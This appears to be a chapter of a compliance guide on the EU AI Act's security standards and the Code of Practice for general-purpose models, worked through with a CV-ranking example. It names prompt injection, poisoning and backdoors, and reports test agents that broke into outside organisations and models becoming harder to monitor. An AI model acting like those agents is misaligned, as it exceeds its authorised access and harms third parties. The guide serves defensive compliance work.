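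According to its scope, the standard will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution achieves its goal. The part on acceptance criteria shares a page with four other headings, so it can be only a few lines long and is unlikely to contain a numerical limit for each kind of attack. The provider will more likely set its own limits, as Article 9 already requires. It would have to choose between 1% and 0.1% before testing, so it could not adjust the limit to suit the results, but the standard would not specify which to choose.

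The last clause covers documentation of everything from the circumstances to the tests. It also covers instructions for use, so the results should reach employers as well as the authorities.

### Leaving ordinary security to other standards

The draft covers only AI-specific security. Its introduction states that "conventional cybersecurity" requirements still apply, but leaves them to existing standards and practices. This keeps the text shorter, avoids a second set of rules on passwords and servers, and lets a company reuse its work for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. It also lets the drafters concentrate on problems that other standards handle badly.

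Five of the company's ten threats are wholly or partly specific to AI: hidden instructions, harmful links in summaries, a tampered base model, manipulated feedback and extraction of data through the model. The other five would fall outside the draft: the hostile file, the stolen administrator account, the flood of documents, the recruiter who denies a change and the user who reads another employer's records. The last of these, which the company added after studying McHire, scored highest. The stolen publishing credentials behind both LiteLLM compromises would also fall outside the draft.

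There is also a legal gap, because Article 15(5) covers attempts to exploit a system's vulnerabilities in general, while the presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers. A provider that fully followed prEN 18282 would still have to prove by other means that its parser was secure. Some providers can do so through the Cyber Resilience Act, but that law may not cover the CV company's online service. The size of the gap will largely depend on the wording of the annex that maps the draft's clauses to the AI Act.

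Real attacks also involve both kinds of security. EchoLeak, for example, got past both an AI classifier and an ordinary link filter. If two teams each tested only their own half, both could pass a product that was still vulnerable to such an attack. The heading on combined tests may address this, but the drafters should require at least one test that follows an attack from beginning to end.

### Letting providers justify alternatives

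One of the draft's four principles is that AI security techniques are still developing and are not equally available for every system. When a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider can use alternative measures if it justifies them in the technical documentation.

A fixed list of measures would soon be out of date and might include some that a provider cannot carry out. For example, the CV company cannot inspect the training data of a base model that someone else trained, so it cannot prevent poisoning at the source. It can still look for backdoors and deny the model access to tools. The flexibility also lets a provider use a new measure that works better than those in the standard.

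But providers may come to read "reasonably attainable" as "affordable". A provider could decide that isolating a model is too expensive, install a filter instead and write a page explaining why. Because the provider of a recruitment system assesses its own compliance, nobody outside the company has to read that page before the product goes on sale. If the standard permits alternatives, the provider could also claim the presumption of conformity for a measure the standard does not describe.

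The Commission may object to this during its review. It has told the Ombudsman that it will check whether the standards offer a "guaranteed level of protection", and an open-ended permission is hard to reconcile with that. A sensible compromise would be to let providers choose their measures but require every alternative to pass the same tests as the measure it replaces. The principle's legal weight is also uncertain because it appears in the introduction, which in a European standard normally contains no requirements.

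### ETSI EN 304 223

EN 304 223 is the older and simpler text. ETSI, the third official European standards body, adopted it on 8 December 2025. It is free, runs to 16 pages and applies to any AI system meant for deployment, high-risk or not. Its 13 principles cover five phases of a system's life.

| Phase | Principles | Example of a requirement in the CV case |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 4 | Give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems |
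| Secure development | 5 | Repeat security evaluations on the base model before using it |
| Secure deployment | 1 | Tell recruiters whether their decisions will retrain the model |
| Secure maintenance | 2 | Log what the system and its users do |
| Secure end of life | 1 | Delete applicants' data and the system's configuration |

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a company can claim conformity while ignoring every "should". Developers and operators shall analyse threats and manage security risks, and shall repeat the process when they add or change a setting. That would have made the CV company reconsider its login assumptions each time it changed them. But covering attacks such as data poisoning is only a "should", so a threat model without any AI-specific attacks could technically pass. The introduction gives indirect prompt injection as a reason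 for having the standard, but none of the provisions mention it.

Testing is divided in the same way. Developers shall test everything they release, and operators shall test a system before deploying it. Both *should* use independent testers with relevant skills. For a recruitment system, this recommendation goes further than the AI Act. The headings of prEN 18282 don't show whether its red-team testers must be independent.

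ETSI EN 304 223 assigns duties to developers, system operators and data custodians, who control data permissions and integrity. These roles only partly match those in the AI Act. The software company develops the CV system and runs it on its own servers, so it is both developer and system operator. An employer is a deployer under the Act, but under ETSI's definitions it may be mainly a data custodian, with its recruiters as end-users. The roles can help a company notice an unassigned task, such as deciding who may correct a false hiring record. The category nearest to applicants, "affected entities", fits them badly because it covers people who are "not directly affected" by the system, which looks like a drafting error.

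Unlike prEN 18282, EN 304 223 covers a good deal of ordinary security. It requires controls on access to interfaces and data, which is directly relevant to McHire, and separate development environments with minimal privileges, which is close to what LiteLLM's build pipeline lacked. It is much less precise about attacks. It requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but doesn't specify how many attacks or how strong. No language model that processes strangers' text could meet that requirement if it is read literally.

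EN 304 223 is a European Standard (EN), and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it, but that does not give it legal force under the AI Act. The Commission addressed its request for standards to CEN and CENELEC rather than ETSI, and the Official Journal has not cited EN 304 223 for the Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. The CV company can still list it in the technical file as a standard it applied, which would be useful evidence of care. A buyer should be wary of a vendor who presents it as proof of compliance.

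### Missed deadlines and a shortened procedure

The Commission requested standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. In June 2025 it revised the request and moved the deadline to August. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines, as the European Parliament records in its timeline of the Act.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that the two organisations also postponed new AI proposals unrelated to the Commission's request.

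National bodies normally vote and comment on a draft in a public enquiry, then hold a formal vote on the revised text. The biggest change is that, if the enquiry is positive, CEN and CENELEC can now skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. An expert who complained in the summer of 2026 that a page on generative AI was too little might therefore see no change in the first edition. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) describes strict time limits for handling comments, which suggests that some revision will still happen. It also reports that the Commission will assess each draft before the enquiry, which is a useful safeguard against legal errors.

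The enquiry on prEN 18282 opened on 7 May 2026, and its German part ran until 15 July. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027 but no enquiry result. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal, lists the draft as under development, along with the drafts on risk management, logging, transparency and human oversight. It is therefore not yet clear from the public record whether the enquiry was positive.

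### EN 18286, the first cited standard

The quality-management standard is further along. EN 18286 sets out how a provider should organise the written procedures that Article 17 requires. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July, while the European Parliament gives October, apparently because the two dates refer to different events. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records the standard's adoption on 12 July and its entry into force as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Official Journal cited it. The presumption of conformity applies from the October date.

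EN 18286 gives the CV company a definite basis for handling testing procedures, changes, suppliers and incidents. But it gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15, and a company with excellent procedures can still sell a model that follows hidden instructions. The claim in CEN-CENELEC's announcement that the standard "changes everything" is therefore too strong.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which many vendors of AI tools hold, is not a substitute. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that Europe wrote its own standard because the Commission's AI Office found in May 2024 that the ISO standard was not fully aligned with the Act. The draft of EN 18286 included a comparison with ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that already holds the certificate does not have to start again.

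EN 18286 took 94 days to go from adoption to citation in the Official Journal. If prEN 18282 appears on 12 January 2027 and takes as long, it will be cited in mid-April, about seven and a half months before the high-risk rules apply to recruitment. That is enough time to rearrange an existing threat model, but rather little for a provider that has to rebuild its system, commission tests and fix the problems found. The CV company should start working from the draft's structure now, but expect the details to change.

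### The Ombudsman's request for openness

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting, and that harmonised standards are part of EU law and should follow that law's principles of openness. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests.

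The Commission replied that standard-setting is a private activity and that it cannot dictate technical content. It does not hold documents showing the experts' affiliations. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, and its staff will review each standard before citing it. In May 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission could legally require more openness.

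Anjinho issued her decision on 25 November and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that the standards undergo meaningful review. She still made a series of suggestions for more open procedures, and publicised them two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). The Commission is not obliged to follow them.

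Officials who review a standard can establish whether it matches the Act. They are less likely to notice that a test is too easy, because weaknesses in AI defences have often been found only when outside researchers attacked them. A vendor with a poor filter would gain from lenient acceptance criteria, and the public cannot find out which companies' experts wrote those criteria. Nothing in the Ombudsman's decision suggests that a vendor weakened prEN 18282 in this way. But a researcher who wanted to check would have to buy the draft, and would still not learn who had argued for each requirement.

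## General-purpose models: the Code of Practice and the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

prEN 18282 covers high-risk systems, but not the general-purpose models inside many of them. The Commission has requested no harmonised standards for those models, according to the European Parliament, and points developers to a voluntary code of practice instead. The duties behind the Code are binding. A developer that ignores the Code has to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

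### Which models pose systemic risk

A model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure before a model exists, so Article 51 adds a presumption based on computing power. As adopted in 2024, it covers any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. A common estimate is

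operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text is just over the line:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵

The largest model in the poisoning experiment by Souly and colleagues took about 2 × 10²² operations, or one five-hundredth of the threshold.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself. Computing power is a crude proxy for capability, since better training methods can produce an equally capable model with less of it. Its advantage is that a developer can calculate it before training starts.

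Fine-tuning rarely makes a company the provider of a model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the CV company's base model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third of its training compute is 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning it once on 50,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 1/100,000 of that threshold.

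### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from their development, sale or use. Providers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure.

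The Commission's list of systemic risks, quoted in Fortune (2026), includes chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The cybersecurity duty therefore has a different purpose from Article 15. The CV company has to stop applicants from manipulating its rankings, while the developer of a leading model also has to stop anyone from stealing the model and using it to harm others. An assessor who finds that a developer guards its weights well learns almost nothing about whether the model follows instructions hidden in a CV.

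### The security goal

Independent experts Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Under this chapter, each signatory defines a security goal that specifies which attackers its protections are meant to stop. The goal must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given its models' current and expected capabilities.

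RAND, an American research organisation, published a more precise scale in 2024. It has five security levels for model weights, each defined by the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

| RAND level | Attacker | Does the Code's goal cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Yes |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Yes |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Yes, this is the closest match to the attackers the Code names |
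| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations | Only if the company expects them |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations | Only if the company expects them |

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3. If that estimate is right, they can stop the attackers the Code names but not a determined intelligence service. The paper also warns that a thief could use the weights for cyberattacks or to help create new pandemics.

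Whether the Code requires more depends on the word "expected". A developer of one of the world's most capable models could hardly claim not to expect interest from foreign states, and its own risk assessment would probably contradict the claim. But the company writes its own goal, and the Code sets no minimum level on RAND's scale.

### Weights and insiders

A signatory keeps a register of every device and location that holds a copy of its unreleased weights. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, restricts physical access to the machines, and sets up alerts for copying to devices it doesn't manage. It also limits which people and programs can access the weights, and audits that access at least every six months. Six months is longer than the gap in LiteLLM's second compromise, in which an attacker got in in October using a key exposed in May.

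Another measure is to limit how fast data can leave the interfaces that have access to the weights. This does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, but it slows copying through those interfaces because the files are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 × 10¹² bits. A thief could copy it in about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, but would need about 93 days at 1 megabit per second, which gives the company far more time to notice.

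The commitment ends when the company publishes the weights, and it doesn't cover a model less capable than one anybody can already download. These exceptions are sensible, but they suit the risk of theft better than the risk of tampering, because a customer still needs to know that a published file is the one the developer released.

The Code requires protections against insiders, including background checks on employees and contractors who could access unreleased weights, and training in recognising and reporting threats. It also treats the model itself as a possible insider. Signatories have to isolate models in sandboxes (closed environments for running software) to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights elsewhere. They also have to check training data for signs of tampering.

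A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This resembles the flexibility in prEN 18282 and carries the same risk that a provider will choose the cheapest alternative.

### Outside review, responsibility and deadlines

The Code provides for outsiders to review a company's security, alongside red teaming and rewards for people who report flaws, and to evaluate its model for systemic risks. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter because few organisations have the necessary skills and can also claim independence from the developers. The AI Office held a workshop on this problem and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose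 AI models*.

Commitment 8 of the Code covers who inside the company is responsible for a risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist, lists four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In a typical company, a board committee would oversee the work, senior managers would own the risks, a risk officer would support and monitor them, and auditors would check that the arrangement works. By comparison, when the accounting company approved its coding assistant, it made the head of engineering the owner of the risks and had the security team monitor the settings, but nobody independent of both checks their work. The company could cheaply add that check by having its internal auditor review the decision once a year.

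The Code also turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Serious incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

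The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Providers of high-risk systems normally have 15 days to report, three times as long as a model developer has to report a breach.

### Who has signed

Most of the relevant providers have signed and are implementing the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta announced that it would not sign.

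A signature on the Code of Practice shows how a company has chosen to meet its duties. It doesn't give a presumption of conformity, and companies that refuse to sign still have the same duties. A customer should therefore treat a signature much like a certificate, as a reason to ask for the documents behind it.

### The model as a possible attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. Days later, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

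An assessor may therefore have to list the model itself among the possible attackers in a threat model. In the CV company's threat model, every deliberate attack begins with a person, whether an applicant, a recruiter or a thief, and the ranking model is only something they exploit. But an agent can cause a breach even when nobody has attacked it, if it pursues a task by means its operator never authorised. The analyst lists the agent as an attacker in order to ask what it could do with each connection it has, without implying any intent.

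Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a misaligned model (one that pursues a goal its operator did not intend) fits an existing security category, insider risk, because it can misuse the access its operator gave it. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) applies methods for vetting and supervising staff to AI systems, and argues that few organisations are thinking seriously about AI insiders. The comparison is useful for permissions and monitoring but weaker for vetting, because a background check on an employee covers years of conduct, while a developer can replace a model overnight.

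The new entry changes little for the CV company, because the ranking model has no tools and the worst it can do is give bad scores. It matters more for the accounting company, where a filter that looks for hostile text in the coding assistant's input can't help if there is none. The container still helps, because its limits on credentials and network addresses apply whatever causes the assistant to act. Consultants need the same kind of limits in their own tests, because a red-team exercise with a capable agent can itself become an incident.

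### The Commission's powers and its questions

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). An implementing regulation in force since 10 August covers the technical means of access, the choice of independent experts and the provider's right to respond (reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026).

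The first formal requests went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions on Article 55. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, later said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

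An official said in a report carried by Euronext that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on a Euronews report, says both companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission was demanding information from the two companies.

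News of a Commission request for additional information emerged in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the questions as a Commission spokesperson described them to the news site Rapporteur. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This may have been a second round of questions or a fuller account of the October requests, since *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions only the October requests.

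Any consultant could use these questions after an incident. The answers to the first two show how large the incident was, and the answer to the third can expose a company that fixed one flaw without changing the process that missed it. The question about monitoring covers a control that other safeguards depend on. The five-day reporting deadline, for example, is of little use if a provider can no longer tell what an agent is doing, because the five days start only when the provider learns that its model was involved.

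On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Neither company has been found to have broken the law.

### Whether the Act covers testing

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, so lawyers doubt that the Commission can act on them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as the first test of how far the law reaches.

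The Commission could reply that Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development, which would mean little if nothing before the launch counted. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could also reply that the exemption only covers activity before a model's release, so it would be a much weaker defence if a company had been testing a model it already sold. The companies can answer that the Act can't govern a model that never reaches the market, and that Article 55 only requires a provider to look back at development once the model is on the market. Both readings are tenable, and a court may have to choose. The exemption is hard to defend on policy grounds, because the organisations that the agents broke into had no part in the research.

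### Self-declarations and flexibility

In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, among others, complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to develop the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell support the letter.

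The complaint is accurate about the Code, because a signatory chooses its own security goal, sets the level of risk it will accept, runs most of the tests and decides whether an exception applies. The AI Office also has few people to check the answers. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, little more than one for each company that received a request in August. Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

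OpenAI argues that rules must be able to adapt as the technology advances, and MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that leading companies want industry-led safety standards. They have an obvious interest in this, but the pace of change supports their case, as it supports the flexibility in prEN 18282. Self-reporting has partly worked, since OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the summer's incidents, but their voluntary documents did not satisfy the AI Office.

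The two positions conflict less than they appear to. A provider can be free to choose its protections while an outsider checks whether they work. Some claims are fairly easy to check. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, passes the threshold in

10²⁵ / (20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.25 million seconds

or about two weeks, so records of chips and hours would expose a provider that badly understated its training. Security is harder to verify, because an inspector can confirm that a register of weights exists without learning whether a thief could get around it. That takes an attack by skilled testers with enough access and time. The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, from July 2026, promises more capacity to evaluate models before they reach the market. Until that capacity exists, the complaint is stronger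 than the defence.

### What a company building on the model receives

Article 53 applies to providers of all general-purpose models, whether or not the models pose systemic risk. It requires providers to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. The Code's Transparency chapter includes a form for this, and signatories should normally answer a customer's request for further information within 14 days. Providers can still protect trade secrets.

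For the CV company, the documents answer the questions in the first two columns. Its consultant has to answer those in the third.

| Information from the model's provider | What the company learns | What the consultant still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and acceptable use | Whether it may use the model for recruitment | Whether the model follows instructions hidden in CVs |
| Size, architecture, input and output formats | How to connect the model to its own software | Whether the surrounding software checks what goes in and comes out |
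| Type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected it | Broadly what the model learned from | Whether anyone planted a backdoor |
| Release date, version and licence | Which model it bought | Whether the file it received is the one the provider released |
| Required software and infrastructure | What it has to install | Whether those packages are safe |

The provider of a model with systemic risk must document its adversarial tests in a file for the AI Office. These tests are the most useful evidence, but Article 53 doesn't require the provider to give customers that part of the file. Some providers publish test results anyway, and OpenAI lists system cards among the resources it offers. Even good results may not hold after the CV company fine-tunes the model, because fine-tuning can weaken its training to refuse harmful requests, so the consultant has to test the finished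 ranking model.

Open models can come with less documentation. A provider is exempt from this part of Article 53 if its model doesn't pose systemic risk and the model's weights, architecture and usage information are public under a free and open-source licence. The company should check for the exemption before it chooses a base model, because it may have to rely on whatever the developer chose to publish.

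Incident reports also go to the authorities, not to customers. The consultant should therefore ask for a contract that requires the supplier to tell the company about a theft of weights, a tampered release or a serious new weakness, preferably within the five days that the Code allows for telling the AI Office. The contract should also require notice before the supplier changes or withdraws a version, so that the company has time to rerun its 300 doctored CVs and commission new attacks. If a supplier withholds documents that Article 53 requires, the company can use the reporting channel that, according to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened for businesses in its position. The company can't use that channel to obtain test results that the law doesn't entitle it to see.
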